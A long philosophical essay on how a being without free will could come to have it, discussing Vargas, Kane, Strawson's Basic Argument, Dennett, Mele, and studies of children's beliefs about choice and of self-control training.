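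In *Building Better Beings*, Vargas (2013) uses a similar idea to justify the whole practice of praise and blame. On his agency cultivation model, the practice is justified because it tends to make people across a community better at recognising and responding to moral considerations. Like Dewey, Vargas justifies blame by its effects, but he doesn't need every act of blame to improve its target, just as a rule against dangerous driving can be justified even if it doesn't improve every driver who breaks it.

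Vargas justifies blame by its effects, which raises the worry that free will no longer matters, since it might be useful to blame people who couldn't have known better as an example to others. He avoids this by holding people responsible only if they were able to detect and respond to the relevant moral considerations in their circumstances, however useful it would be to blame them. He thinks this ability depends on circumstances, so someone might have it at home but not in a panicking crowd. Critics doubt that the two parts of his theory fit together neatly, since he defends the practice of blame by its results but decides who is responsible by what they were able to do.

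Daniel's year of practice may have depended on exchanges like Leo's. Suppose his sister was in the car when he nearly hit a cyclist, and she was furious. He first told her that nothing had happened. She asked him to imagine that she had been on the bicycle, and on later drives he began to notice cyclists. But he may have learned only to drive slowly when she was in the car. His driving on the evenings when he was alone would show whether he had become more responsive to the reason itself.

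### Whether practice already takes a will

A being that cannot yet choose cannot choose to practise, which seems to rule out learning free will as a skill.

People can practise a skill without deciding to. Babies learn to talk without resolving to learn a language. The children in Mischel's experiments were trying to get two marshmallows, not to improve their characters. Bermúdez describes a man, Tom, who is saving for a house and sees a rare bottle of wine on sale. He imagines opening the door of his new home, then looks at his shopping list, then rings his husband, who tells him to leave it. After a few evenings like this, Tom may begin to feel wary before he enters the shop because he has learned that it tempts him, even though he was only trying to save money.

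Wanting something and trying to get it require much less than free will, since toddlers and dogs do both. A child can therefore begin practising with very little ability to weigh reasons, and use each small improvement to make the next one. Other people can also start the process, as Leo's neighbour did.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns people who never improve. McGeer asks whether a man who is too lazy to think about how he treats others was able to overcome his laziness. If he wasn't, people are blaming him for something he couldn't help. If he was, something must explain why he didn't, and if that was chance, it isn't his fault either. She thinks this is a serious problem for accounts that treat responsiveness as a fixed disposition, like the fragility of a glass.

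McGeer believes that the skill view can explain why people genuinely deserve blame. On her view, to blame the lazy man is to demand that he become more responsive, which gives other people a good reason to blame him, at least if he can still learn. But a free-will sceptic would say that he doesn't come to deserve blame just because it might improve him. The skill view can explain how someone starts learning to choose freely, but it cannot show that the lazy man is responsible for having been slow to learn if his temperament and teachers account for that.

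### Whether the skill is only an aid

Descartes and Sartre could accept nearly everything above and still say that practice only helps people use a freedom they already have. Bermúdez gives them some support. He describes self-control as a purely instrumental skill that people use only to remove obstacles to what they care about, so a bank robber can use it to stay calm.

There is a better case for treating responsiveness to reasons as part of free will itself. Suppose someone could neither recognise reasons nor act on them. She might still move one way or the other, but it is hard to see what ability she would have left for self-control or good advice to improve, just as glasses cannot help someone who has no sight. For compatibilists who identify free will with reasons-responsiveness, someone who learns to respond to reasons thereby acquires free will.

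Another objection is that people can choose not to use their skills. A good pianist can play badly on purpose, so perhaps free will is whatever decides whether to use the skill. But deciding when to think carefully is itself part of deliberating well. A woman who signs a contract without reading it because she is in a hurry has weighed her time against the risk, perhaps badly. We can explain her choice without a second will that controls her ability to weigh reasons.

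A libertarian will object that someone could respond to reasons very well and still lack the power to cause her own decisions, which O'Connor thinks free will requires. On this view, Daniel's year of practice gave him more reasons to consider when deciding how fast to drive, but he must already have had the power to decide.

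## What studies of children and of training show

Some psychologists have studied what children believe by asking them whether people can choose to act differently. Others have measured the capacity for self-control in people of different ages or after training. No experiment could show whether Daniel had a libertarian power to decide before his year of practice, since he might have driven exactly the same way without that power.

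### What children think can limit a choice

The philosopher Shaun Nichols ran some of the earliest experiments on children's beliefs about choice, which he describes in *The Folk Psychology of Free Will* (2004). An experimenter slid open the lid of a box and touched the bottom, and children said whether she had to do that or could have done something else. They answered the same question about a ball that rested on the lid and fell in when the lid opened. Nearly all of them thought the person could have done something else and the ball could not.

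The children may have meant only that the experimenter would have done something else if she had wanted to, so Nichols described other events, such as someone doing something wrong and a pot of water boiling. He told children to imagine that everything in the world stayed the same up to that moment. They said more often that the water had to boil than that the person had to act as she did. These answers are closer to the strict reading of "able". But a young child may find it hard to hold everything fixed, including the person's thoughts, and may imagine her changing her mind just beforehand.

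In *Developing intuitions about free will between ages four and six* (2015), Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues report five experiments that measured children's beliefs about what can take away a person's choice. In one, children heard about Mary, who was standing on a stool. Four-year-olds said that she could choose to step off, but not that she could choose to step off and float. When told that she had already stepped off, they said that she could have chosen to stay on it.

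In other experiments, a child and an experimenter each drew a picture. The child then said whether she could have chosen to draw the same thing as the experimenter. Children said yes if they had been able to see the experimenter's drawing and no if they hadn't. So by about four, children seem to understand that not knowing something can limit a person's choices, much as gravity can.

The last two experiments tested whether children think a person's own desires also limit her choices. Children judged whether she could leave a tasty cookie uneaten or eat a disgusting cracker. Six-year-olds said yes more often than four-year-olds. Children of both ages were more confident that she could eat the cracker than that she could leave the cookie, although many adults would find leaving the cookie easier.

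Most of the children who said that a character could go against a desire explained this by adding something to the story, such as that she could leave the cookie because she was too full or because it had a lot of sugar. They seem to have had the looser kind of ability in mind, since they were describing what she would do if her desires or circumstances were different. Only about 14% of the explanations claimed more than this, such as one child's statement that "you can choose even if you don't want to."

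### Children in Beijing and Berkeley

Children might come to believe in free will by noticing that they are getting better at controlling their impulses. If so, children with more self-control should claim more freedom. Researchers could test this by comparing Chinese and American preschoolers, because the Chinese children had done better on several tests of self-control. For *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?* (2016), Wente, Bridgers and colleagues repeated the two experiments about desires with 67 four- and six-year-olds from a preschool in Beijing. They compared the answers with those of the 66 children Kushnir's team had tested in Berkeley, California.

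Some of the Beijing children answered questions about a doll called Nini. Could she choose to eat soup she thought was yucky, or did she have to leave it? Could she choose not to eat a cake she liked, or did she have to eat it? Other children answered similar questions about themselves, using foods and activities they had picked. The experimenter told them that their mother or father would allow either choice, because American children in pilot tests had thought "have to" referred to their parents' rules.

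Each child answered two questions about doing something unwanted and two about holding back, and scored a point for every "choose" answer. A child who guessed would average 1 out of 2 on each pair. Children in the two countries did not differ reliably on the questions about doing something unwanted, and the average score on these rose from 1.00 at age four to 1.35 at six. Children said more often that other people could choose to do something unwanted (1.43) than that they themselves could (0.91).

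The average score on holding back also rose with age, from 0.50 to 1.11, but the American children averaged 1.15 and the Chinese children only 0.46. Guessing can't account for a score that low, so many of the Chinese children must have thought that Nini had to eat the cake. Three of the 67 Chinese children explained an answer at least once by saying that a person can simply choose whatever she wants, compared with ten of the 66 American children.

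The Mandarin wording probably did not put children off saying "choose". To check this, the researchers asked another 29 Chinese children about ordinary actions that nobody in the story was reluctant to do, such as sitting in a chair. Twenty-four of them gave the "choose" answer to all four questions.

The Chinese children claimed less freedom to hold back, although Chinese children tend to do better on tests of self-control. This counts against the idea that children simply infer free will from their own successes, as does their view that other people have more freedom than they do. But Wente and colleagues did not measure these children's self-control, and the earlier comparisons between the countries did not include a real temptation. The marble-run experiment tested belief and self-control together, and the children who claimed more freedom did not wait longer.

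Culture may explain part of the difference. A child might think that a rule directly determines what someone does, without the person weighing it against her desires and choosing. Chernyak, Kushnir and colleagues (2013) found some evidence of this in *A comparison of American and Nepalese children's concepts of freedom of choice and social constraint*, which also measures beliefs. Children aged four to eleven from both countries thought that people could choose what to draw. Older American children were more likely than younger ones to say that someone could choose to break a social rule, such as by wearing pyjamas to school, but older Nepalese children were not.

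But children also seem to do more than copy the adults around them. In both Beijing and Berkeley, they were readier to say that other people could freely act against a desire than that they themselves could. They also found it easier to imagine someone doing something unpleasant than resisting something pleasant. Wente and colleagues conclude that children combine their own experience, what they see others do and what their culture teaches. The samples are too small and local to support strong conclusions about China or the United States as a whole. The researchers also compared different children at four and at six, rather than following the same children as they grew up.

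If this conclusion is right, people acquire the belief in free will, partly by learning it from others. The six-year-olds in Beijing were less likely than those in Berkeley to say that they could resist a cake, but this does not mean that they had less free will, because no one tested whether they could resist one.

### How self-control changes with age and practice

Tests of executive function measure a capacity, the group of mental abilities that people use to hold back impulses, keep a goal in mind and switch between tasks. This capacity improves a good deal in early childhood. For example, six-year-olds are better than four-year-olds at saying "day" when shown a picture of the night. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 17 tests from 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Performance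 improved quickly between about 10 and 15, then more slowly, and reached adult levels at 18 to 20.

Children might improve in this way because their brains mature, because they learn, or both. In *Does One Year of Schooling Improve Children's Cognitive Control and Alter Associated Brain Activation?*, Brod, Bunge and Shing (2017) tried to separate these explanations by following five-year-olds in Germany whose birthdays fell close to the cut-off date for starting school. Some started school that year, while others of almost the same age stayed in kindergarten. Over the year, the schoolchildren's accuracy on a test of executive function improved more than the kindergartners' did. So maturing cannot be the whole explanation, though the study doesn't show which part of school made the difference.

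Attempts to train self-control directly have been less successful. Many are based on the idea that self-control works like a muscle, and that exercising it on one task strengthens it for others. In a typical study, adults use their non-dominant hand to brush their teeth and open doors for two weeks. The researchers then test whether the participants have improved at something unrelated, such as persisting with a hard puzzle.

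Friese, Frankenbach and colleagues (2017) pooled 33 studies of this kind in *Does Self-Control Training Improve Self-Control?* and found that training improved self-control by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The average trained person did better than about 62% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. But researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the average too high. Correcting for this by several methods lowered the estimates to between 0.13 and 0.24, which would put the average trained person ahead of roughly 55% to 59% of untrained people.

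Even the corrected figures may be too high. Effects tended to be larger when the comparison group had done nothing, so some of the trained people may have improved because they expected to. Effects also tended to be larger when supporters of the muscle theory had helped to write the study. In *Does self-control improve with practice?*, Miles, Sheeran and colleagues (2016) trained some of their 174 participants for six weeks and compared them with people who did other exercises and with people who did nothing. The trained participants kept up their training well, but they did not improve on any measure of self-control, in the laboratory or in daily life.

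Programmes for children look more promising. In *Effectiveness of Universal Self-regulation–Based Interventions in Children and Adolescents*, Pandey, Hale and colleagues (2018) reviewed 49 studies with about 23,000 participants, most of them young children. The programmes included special lessons, physical exercise and work with families, and the pooled effect was about 0.42. This can't be compared directly with the figure for adults, because the participants, training and measures all differed. Still, if self-control is a skill, we would expect people to gain more from learning methods that suit particular temptations than from exercises such as opening doors with their non-dominant hand.

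These studies concern only part of what free will might require. Daniel improved mostly by noticing more reasons, and practising self-control by opening doors with her left hand for a year might not make someone any more likely to notice a cyclist. The disappointing results for adults are therefore evidence against one way of training self-control, but they provide very little evidence about whether people can learn to recognise reasons.

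### Whether the feeling of choosing is a superstition

People usually feel that they decide to do something and that their decision makes it happen. Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, propose that this feeling is an illusion that people learn the way pigeons learn superstitions. They think the belief in free will then arises from this feeling. Their hypothesis doesn't cover self-control or any other capacity.

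A hungry pigeon that gets food by pecking at a hopper will soon peck at it regularly. In experiments published in 1948, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons also formed habits when a clock delivered the food at fixed intervals, regardless of what they did. A pigeon tended to repeat whatever it was doing just before the food arrived. It was then likely to be doing this again when the next food came, which strengthened the habit. Some birds turned in circles, and others thrust their heads into a corner of the cage.

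Kansala and colleagues assume that prior causes determine everything people do. They think something similar to the pigeon's learning then happens in four steps:

- Activity builds up in the parts of the brain that prepare movements, as a result of earlier causes that the person did not choose.
- Her brain uses this activity to predict what she is about to do, so she has a sense of the movement before it happens.
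- The movement follows, as it was always going to, and the match between prediction and movement is itself rewarding. Circuits that use the chemical dopamine, which is important in learning from rewards, strengthen the connection.
- After countless repetitions, she experiences the prediction as a decision that caused the movement.

They compare this to lightning and thunder. An electrical discharge causes both, but people might suppose that the flash causes the bang because they see it first. On this account, the feeling of deciding is like the flash. Once someone has this feeling, she also assumes that other people have free will.

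Part of the evidence Kansala and colleagues cite concerns the timing of decisions. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity began to build up hundreds of milliseconds before people reported an urge to move. Later researchers used brain scans to predict decisions seven to ten seconds before people were aware of making them. Kansala and colleagues acknowledge that the activity Libet measured may not mark the start of a decision. In the best-known brain-scan study, researchers correctly predicted which of two buttons a person would press only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could reflect a slight leaning towards one button that the person was still free to resist.

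Other evidence shows that people can feel in control when they are not. In one experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to influence whether people moved a left or right finger, and the participants still felt that they had chosen freely. In another, people believed that their brain activity was moving bars on a screen, but it had no effect. While they felt in control, areas of the brain involved in planning movements and in learning from rewards were active. Magicians also get people to pick a particular card and still feel that they could have picked any other.

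These findings show that the feeling of control can be mistaken, but not that people acquire it by conditioning. None of the experiments followed the feeling as it developed in a baby, or changed how often a movement matched a prediction to see whether the feeling grew or faded. Findings about illness don't clearly support the hypothesis either. Kansala and colleagues report that people with schizophrenia hold more superstitious beliefs than healthy people, and that those with more severe delusions and hallucinations have a weaker experience of free will. If the experience of free will is a superstition, one might expect it to be stronger in a group prone to superstition. Kansala and colleagues could reply that schizophrenia leads people to credit their actions to outside forces instead, but they would then need to explain why superstitious learning favors outside forces over the self.

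Even if people learn to feel free by conditioning, the feeling might be accurate. Skinner's pigeons learned in a similar way when pecking released the food and when a clock did. A pigeon that learned to peck because pecking released food had learned something true about its cage, while one that learned to turn in circles as the clock released food had not. Evidence that people learn to feel that their decisions cause their actions therefore doesn't settle whether their decisions do cause them.

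Determinism does not settle whether conscious decisions cause actions either. A working food hopper can be completely deterministic, and pecking would still cause it to release food. Similarly, a woman's decision to ring her sister could have causes going back to before her birth and still make her pick up the phone. To show that her decision has no effect, one would need evidence that she would have picked up the phone without it. Kansala and colleagues concede that if conscious decisions do cause actions, their model is unnecessary.

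They also claim that the experience of free will is the only evidence for its existence. That might be true of the ability to do otherwise on the strict reading, since nobody can rewind the world to test it. But a compatibilist who identifies free will with reasons-responsiveness can find evidence in what people do. Daniel's driving when he is alone is evidence of how well he responds to reasons, however free he feels. He would notice cyclists just as well even if he felt free only because of conditioning.

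### When the law starts to hold children responsible

Kansala and colleagues argue that offenders could not have acted differently, so societies should treat crime as a medical problem. They would allow punishment only to change behaviour, and would separate dangerous people from others while treating them with care. Criminal law generally assumes instead that most people become responsible for their actions, and countries set a minimum age for this responsibility.

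The age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. A nine-year-old in London who sets fire to a shed has not committed a crime, although social workers may become involved. In 2007, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child treated 12 as the lowest acceptable age. In 2019, its *General Comment No. 24* recommended at least 14.

The committee argued, partly on scientific grounds, that children of 12 and 13 are unlikely to understand the effects of their actions or to follow criminal proceedings, because the front part of the brain is still developing. But it is still developing at 16 too, and tests of executive function show steady improvement through these years without a jump at 14. The research can support the claim that 10 is too young, but it doesn't identify one correct age. Countries also have to consider how a trial and a criminal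 record affect a child, which is a separate question from whether she could have controlled herself.

A minimum age gives every child the same legal status on the same birthday, even though their abilities differ. Under some laws, courts also assess the individual child. Until 1998, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a child aged 10 to 13 knew that what she did was seriously wrong. Parliament abolished this requirement, so a court can now convict a ten-year-old without that proof.

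Under German law, a court can hold someone aged 14 to 17 criminally responsible only if they were mature enough at the time to see that the act was wrong and to act on that understanding. This two-part test closely resembles Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between recognising reasons and reacting to them. Children under 14 cannot be tried, even if they would pass both parts.

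## How a being without free will could come to have it

The British philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that to be truly responsible for a crime, a person would have to have made herself into someone who would commit it, and that nobody could ever meet this requirement. German courts do not apply it when they try a fourteen-year-old. If Strawson is right, no amount of growing, learning or practice could turn a newborn into someone who truly deserves blame.

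### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls his reasoning the Basic Argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People act as they do because of how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for an act, a person must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some crucial mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have deliberately made herself that way.
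4. She could have done this only if she already had some values and preferences to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must be truly responsible for those earlier values and preferences.
6. That would take an earlier choice, made from an earlier self, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything they do.

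Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her income to famine relief because she is generous. At twenty she was stingy, and she trained herself out of it. But she did so because she already cared about other people's suffering and had the patience to change a habit. If she had worked on those traits too, she did so because of some earlier concern. This chain goes back to the first time she tried to change herself. What she tried then, and how well it went, came from her genes and early childhood.

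Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but denies that they can do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the result. If a random event in the woman's brain had made her more generous, she would be no more responsible for that event than for her genes. He therefore thinks the argument works whether or not determinism is true.

Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible to say that some people justly suffer for ever in hell while others are justly rewarded in heaven. One can understand this idea without believing in heaven or hell. He thinks most people believe they have such responsibility, largely because of how choosing feels. In his example, a woman going to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note meets someone collecting for the charity Oxfam on the steps of the shop. Her choice seems entirely up to her, and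 it would still seem so if she had accepted the Basic Argument that morning. In *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, an interview with the philosopher Tamler Sommers, Strawson calls the impossibility of free will provable "with complete certainty" but admits that he can't really accept it himself.

Compatibilists usually deny step 2. They hold that the woman is responsible for her gift if she gave it without threats, compulsion or anything similar, however she came to be generous. On this view the regress is real but does not undermine responsibility, because responsibility does not require an end to it. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in this weaker sense, but he thinks justice requires more. He thinks punishing people for what they do is ultimately no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour.

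In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman also rejects step 2, but he does not accept that compatibilists must settle for a weaker kind of responsibility. Constitutive luck is luck in what sort of person one is. Hartman argues that common sense is divided about it, since some ordinary ideas about true responsibility support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it. For example, people who learn that a bully grew up with violent parents often feel sorry for him but still resent him. If common sense is divided, Strawson can't simply appeal to it to support step 2.

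Another way to resist the argument is to separate the person from her character. The mid-twentieth-century philosopher C. A. Campbell held that character cannot explain a free choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such choices occur only in moral temptation, when a person's character inclines her to act against her moral ideal. Her self then decides whether to follow her character or her ideal, so she could be responsible for the decision without being responsible for her character. Strawson replies that the self must also decide either because of how it is or by chance, so the same argument applies to the self. O'Connor, who thinks that persons themselves cause their free decisions, has to answer the same objection.

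### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane, an American libertarian, grants Strawson more than most critics do. In *Libertarianism* (2009), he agrees that someone who acts from her character must be at least partly responsible for having it. He defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator and sustainer of one's own purposes, which requires a person to be responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for her actions.

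If every act had a sufficient cause in the person's earlier character, this requirement would create an infinite regress. Kane concludes that some of the choices that shape a person's character, which he calls self-forming actions, must have no sufficient cause or motive. The regress stops at these actions because nothing earlier was enough to produce them. In effect, Kane denies step 5, at least for the first such choice, because he holds that a person can be responsible for how she resolves a conflict between two motives without having created both of them.

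Kane's standard example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help, but she also wants to reach the meeting. Kane supposes that she makes an effort to choose each, and that the efforts occur in two connected networks of neurons. The conflict makes her brain sensitive enough for tiny undetermined events in single neurons to affect her choice, and each network becomes a source of noise that hinders the other. She chooses when activity in one network reaches a threshold. Nothing beforehand determines which network that will be, but either way she does something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts at that moment.

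Kane offers this account of the brain as a suggestion. He notes that the brain can process different kinds of information at once, but this falls far short of showing that inner conflict magnifies undetermined events. Strawson adds that if responsibility depends on such events, we can never know whether anyone is responsible, because no observation could prove determinism false.

Kane's view covers a whole life, so this example follows one person over many years. Nina is seven when she kicks a ball through a neighbour's greenhouse. She badly wants to let her brother take the blame, but she also wants to own up, and after an awful half-hour she does own up. At fifteen she gets the answers to an exam, struggles with herself for an evening, and cheats. At twenty-four, as a laboratory technician, she mixes up two patients' samples and admits it, although she could lose her job for doing so.

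At forty-five, Nina runs the laboratory. She notices a mistake in a report she has already sent and immediately rings the hospital. She is not tempted to hide it, and given her character, perhaps she could not have hidden it. Kane still counts the call as an act of her own free will, because she helped form that character through earlier choices that could have gone the other way. He thinks only those earlier choices have to be undetermined. If her honesty had come entirely from her genes and upbringing, she would still have made the call voluntarily and for good reasons. She would have had freedom of action, which Kane accepts is compatible with determinism, but not free will.

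### The luck objection

Suppose each of Nina's three struggles was as likely to end one way as the other. Her choices could then have followed eight equally likely sequences, from all honest to all dishonest. One possible Nina lies about the greenhouse, cheats in the exam and hides the mix-up, and at forty-five she covers up the mistake in her report without hesitating. She has the same genes and parents as the Nina who rings the hospital, and their lives were identical until that half-hour when they were seven.

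The luck objection is that nothing about Nina explains why she became one of these women rather than the other. Before the first choice, the two had the same motives, efforts and thoughts. If undetermined events in a few neurons made the difference, the honest Nina seems to have been lucky. If undetermined efforts of will improve his character, Strawson asks Kane, "why am I not merely lucky?"

Kane answers that someone can be responsible for succeeding even if chance affected whether they succeeded. In one of his examples, a man arguing with his wife swings his arm at her favourite glass table, meaning to break it. Undetermined events in the nerves of his arm make it uncertain whether he will hit hard enough. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by telling her that chance did it. Kane also argues that a lower chance of success doesn't reduce guilt. He imagines three assassins who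 each kill a prime minister, with a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of hitting the target. It would be absurd, he argues, to match their sentences to those chances by giving them 50, 80 and 100 years.

Kane grants that the first assassin had less control over the outcome than the third. He also agrees that nobody controls the undetermined neurons, but people don't control individual neurons in ordinary actions either. They control larger processes, such as swinging an arm or doing a sum in a noisy room, which can succeed despite interference.

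These examples show that an undetermined result can be someone's fault. But the assassin wanted only one result, and people blame him largely for trying to bring it about. He would still be guilty of attempted murder if he missed. Nina wanted two incompatible things when she was seven, and in every version of that half-hour she tried to do both. If we judged her by what she was trying to do, the girl who owned up and the girl who lied would deserve the same.

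Kane recognises this difference, so he says that a person in Nina's position makes two efforts. Whichever one succeeds, she has voluntarily done something she was trying to do. This answers the charge that her choice was an accident, like dropping a plate, but it doesn't explain why she deserves praise for one outcome and blame for the other. It also seems odd that people who are torn would try to make both choices at once, when they more often seem to want both and to be trying to decide. *Wanting, Willing, Trying and Kane's Theory of Free Will* (2011) argues that the criticisms of these double efforts succeed, but that Kane could drop the efforts and answer the luck objection with the person's conflicting wants alone.

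The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made a different objection to Kane, that some people might never go through the kind of struggle Kane requires. Kane would have to say that they lack free will, though they would seem just like everyone else. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* finds that Dennett's attack on the distinction between self-forming actions and other choices relies on controversial assumptions. It argues instead that Kane's own picture of the brain implies all choices are undetermined, including Nina's call to the hospital. *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism* adds the worry that many undetermined choices could then happen in the background without the person noticing. Someone who formed her character by snap decisions she barely noticed would have had little control over what she became.

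### A child's first self-forming action

If owning up about the greenhouse was Nina's first self-forming action, no earlier free choice had contributed to it. She had not chosen her concern for her neighbour, her fear of punishment, or the strength of either. At seven she could take no credit for her motives. At twenty-four she could take some for her wish to be honest, because she had acted on it as a child.

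Kane's requirement does not rule out a free first choice. Under it, Nina must be responsible for any sufficient cause of what she did, and there wasn't one. But the lack of a sufficient cause doesn't explain why the choice was free, since radioactive atoms also decay without one. Kane would explain it by saying that she acted voluntarily, on purpose and for reasons she endorsed at the time.

A two-year-old who is torn between hugging her brother and biting him may also have undetermined noise in her brain. If she isn't responsible and Nina is, the difference must lie in what Nina can do. Nina can understand that her own brother will suffer for something he didn't do, and she can treat this as a reason to speak up. Children gain these abilities by growing and learning, and a compatibilist would point to the same ones. Indeterminism then lets Nina settle something that her past left open, but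 it doesn't supply the abilities that distinguish her from the toddler.

So Kane's view leaves part of the regress in place. Nina had some say in which motive she acted on, but none in which motives she was torn between. A girl whose family taught her to steal might be torn between robbing a neighbour and staying in bed. Whichever she chose, she would have had no chance to form the character that Nina began to form at seven.

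Alfred Mele has suggested that libertarians should admit that luck plays a part in such choices. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he argues that a young child's decision can be partly a matter of luck at the moment she makes it, and that she can still deserve a very small amount of credit or blame. Through many such decisions she changes how likely she is to choose well later, so by adulthood she has partly shaped those odds herself. David Blumenfeld challenges this solution in a paper discussed in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Present Luck and Little Agents* (2011). If Nina's choice at seven was luck, the low stakes explain why nobody would blame her much, but not why she would deserve any blame at all.

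### Dennett and the first mammal

Dennett thought that looking for a first free choice was a mistake. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he compares the search to an argument that mammals cannot exist. According to that argument, every mammal has a mammal for a mother, so a single mammal would require an infinite line of mammal ancestors. But there have been only finitely many mammals, so there cannot have been any.

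The conclusion is false, and the error is in the first premise. Mammals descend from reptiles through a long series of animals called therapsids, which are hard to classify as either. Each generation closely resembled the one before, so no reptile ever gave birth to an unmistakable mammal, and mammals came into existence without a first one.

Dennett thought that choices come to be up to a person in a similar way. In a passage that Vallicella quotes in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, he says that a choice can be up to him because its "parents", such as his own recent choices, were up to him, and so were their parents, "not to infinity, but far enough back". If we follow Nina's honesty back from age forty-five, we find choices that were less and less up to her, and we don't have to identify the moment when she first had free will. At seven she could resist lying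 with great effort, at four she could say sorry if her father prompted her, and at one she could do neither.

Dennett uses the mammal example against the incompatibilist argument that our acts cannot be up to us if they follow from the distant past and the laws of nature. Vallicella objects that Dennett never identifies a false premise in that argument. It is harder to see what is wrong with saying that the past and the laws are not up to us than to see that not every mammal has a mammal for a mother.

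A compatibilist can reply that the argument also needs the premise that an act is not up to someone if it is completely fixed by things that are not up to her. Dennett must reject that premise, but the story about mammals gives him little reason to, because it shows only that a process can lack a sharp beginning. An incompatibilist could agree that Nina's abilities grew gradually and still say that no stage of that growth was up to her if the distant past fixed every stage.

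The comparison works better against Strawson. In step 5 of his argument, he claims that a person is responsible for what comes from her earlier values only if she is responsible for those values. This looks very similar to the premise that every mammal's mother is a mammal. If we reject step 5, a responsible adult can develop from a less responsible child, who developed from a baby who was not responsible at all.

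However, biologists can give up the premise that every mammal has a mammal for a mother, because being a mammal depends on an animal's own features, such as producing milk, and not on what its mother was. Strawson thinks responsibility does depend on where a person's values came from. On his view, nobody can be more responsible for a choice than for the values behind it, so a baby who starts with no responsibility will still have none after a thousand small steps. Dennett therefore needs to explain how responsibility could first rise above zero.

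### Whether Dennett changes the standard

If responsibility depends on what people can do, Dennett can explain how children acquire it, because practice can give them new abilities. His gradual story therefore explains very well how someone could acquire free will in the compatibilist sense. It doesn't explain how someone could acquire the kind of responsibility Strawson describes, and Dennett did not claim it did. He conceded that tradition gives free will properties that his variety lacks, and added, "So much the worse for tradition, I say." *Daniel Dennett's Choice* calls this a "confession in small print". Later, in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) set aside the question of free will and defended autonomy instead, saying that it is real whether or not free will is an illusion.

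Dennett uses a different standard from Strawson's. Whether that is a fault depends on which standard people apply when they blame each other, and Strawson's may be too high. Someone who thinks no human could deserve eternal torment can still think fifteen-year-old Nina deserved an angry talk from her teacher.

But sceptics also deny that she deserved the angry talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that they reject what philosophers call basic desert, and with it backward-looking blame, resentment and retributive punishment. In a 2018 exchange with Dennett, quoted in Philosophics' *Physics of Free Will*, the philosopher Gregg Caruso argues that nobody ever truly deserves blame or praise, because what we do and the way we are ultimately result from factors beyond our control. If he is right, making the punishment smaller would not make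 it fair.

Dennett has shown that the lack of a first free act is no reason to deny that free will exists. To answer Caruso, he would also need to show that Nina's abilities at fifteen were enough for her to deserve her teacher's anger. The best evidence is probably how people judge ordinary cases, but Hartman may be right that those judgements conflict.

### Mele and the first responsible act

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers the case of Mickey, a nice little boy who does something kind for a playmate. Mickey has known for some time that his choices have effects, and he has just begun to see himself as someone whom others can fairly thank or resent. He also responds to reasons well enough to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. Mele supposes that this is the first act for which Mickey has any moral responsibility, though he allows for a grey area in which it is unclear whether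 a child has any.

By hypothesis, Mickey was not responsible for anything he did before this, so he is not responsible for any part of the state of mind that led him to be kind. Yet many people would give him a little credit. According to one principle, very close to Strawson's step 2, people are responsible for an act only if they are responsible for some part of the inner condition behind it. Mele concludes that this principle must be false if real children ever become responsible for what they do.

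Strawson could reply that the principle is true, so children never become truly responsible, even when they grow up. Mele does not try to rule this out, since he assumes for the sake of argument that moral responsibility is common. The choice is between two claims that many people find plausible, and how plausible they are depends on how much responsibility is in question. For example, it is easy to believe that Mickey deserves thanks but very hard to believe that he could deserve heaven.

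Mele also suggests a weaker principle that he thinks might be true. Someone who has no responsibility for her inner condition may be responsible for an act, but not as fully as an adult can be. This would give Dennett a way to explain how responsibility begins small and grows, which his comparison with mammals does not provide. Mickey would deserve slight credit for his kindness even though he had earned none before. The kindness would also help to form his character, and years later he could be more fully responsible for acting from that character. Mele notes that even before this first act, Mickey had probably learned from the results of his actions and changed his behaviour, so he already had some control over his values, though too little to make him responsible for them.

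The regress would then end at a trivial act by a small child, though the child still would not have chosen his starting values. Mele quotes the philosopher Michael McKenna, who calls it "just dumb luck" which values children start with, but thinks they can be "a teeny bit free and responsible" when they first act on them. Mickey happened to start out nice, but a boy who started out as a bully might have to do much more to become equally kind.

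A child's slow start may not be the only way to become a responsible agent. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as a full-grown agent with beliefs, desires and values, and with the ability to shed any value at once. He doesn't claim that such a being is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for her first act, even though she has had no time to learn anything. If the weaker principle is true, that responsibility could not be full-blown, even if the act were a murder. Mele thinks many people find such cases hard to judge because Athena is as new to acting as Mickey is, but can do things for which people would normally blame an adult.

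## Whether it matters how a person's values were acquired

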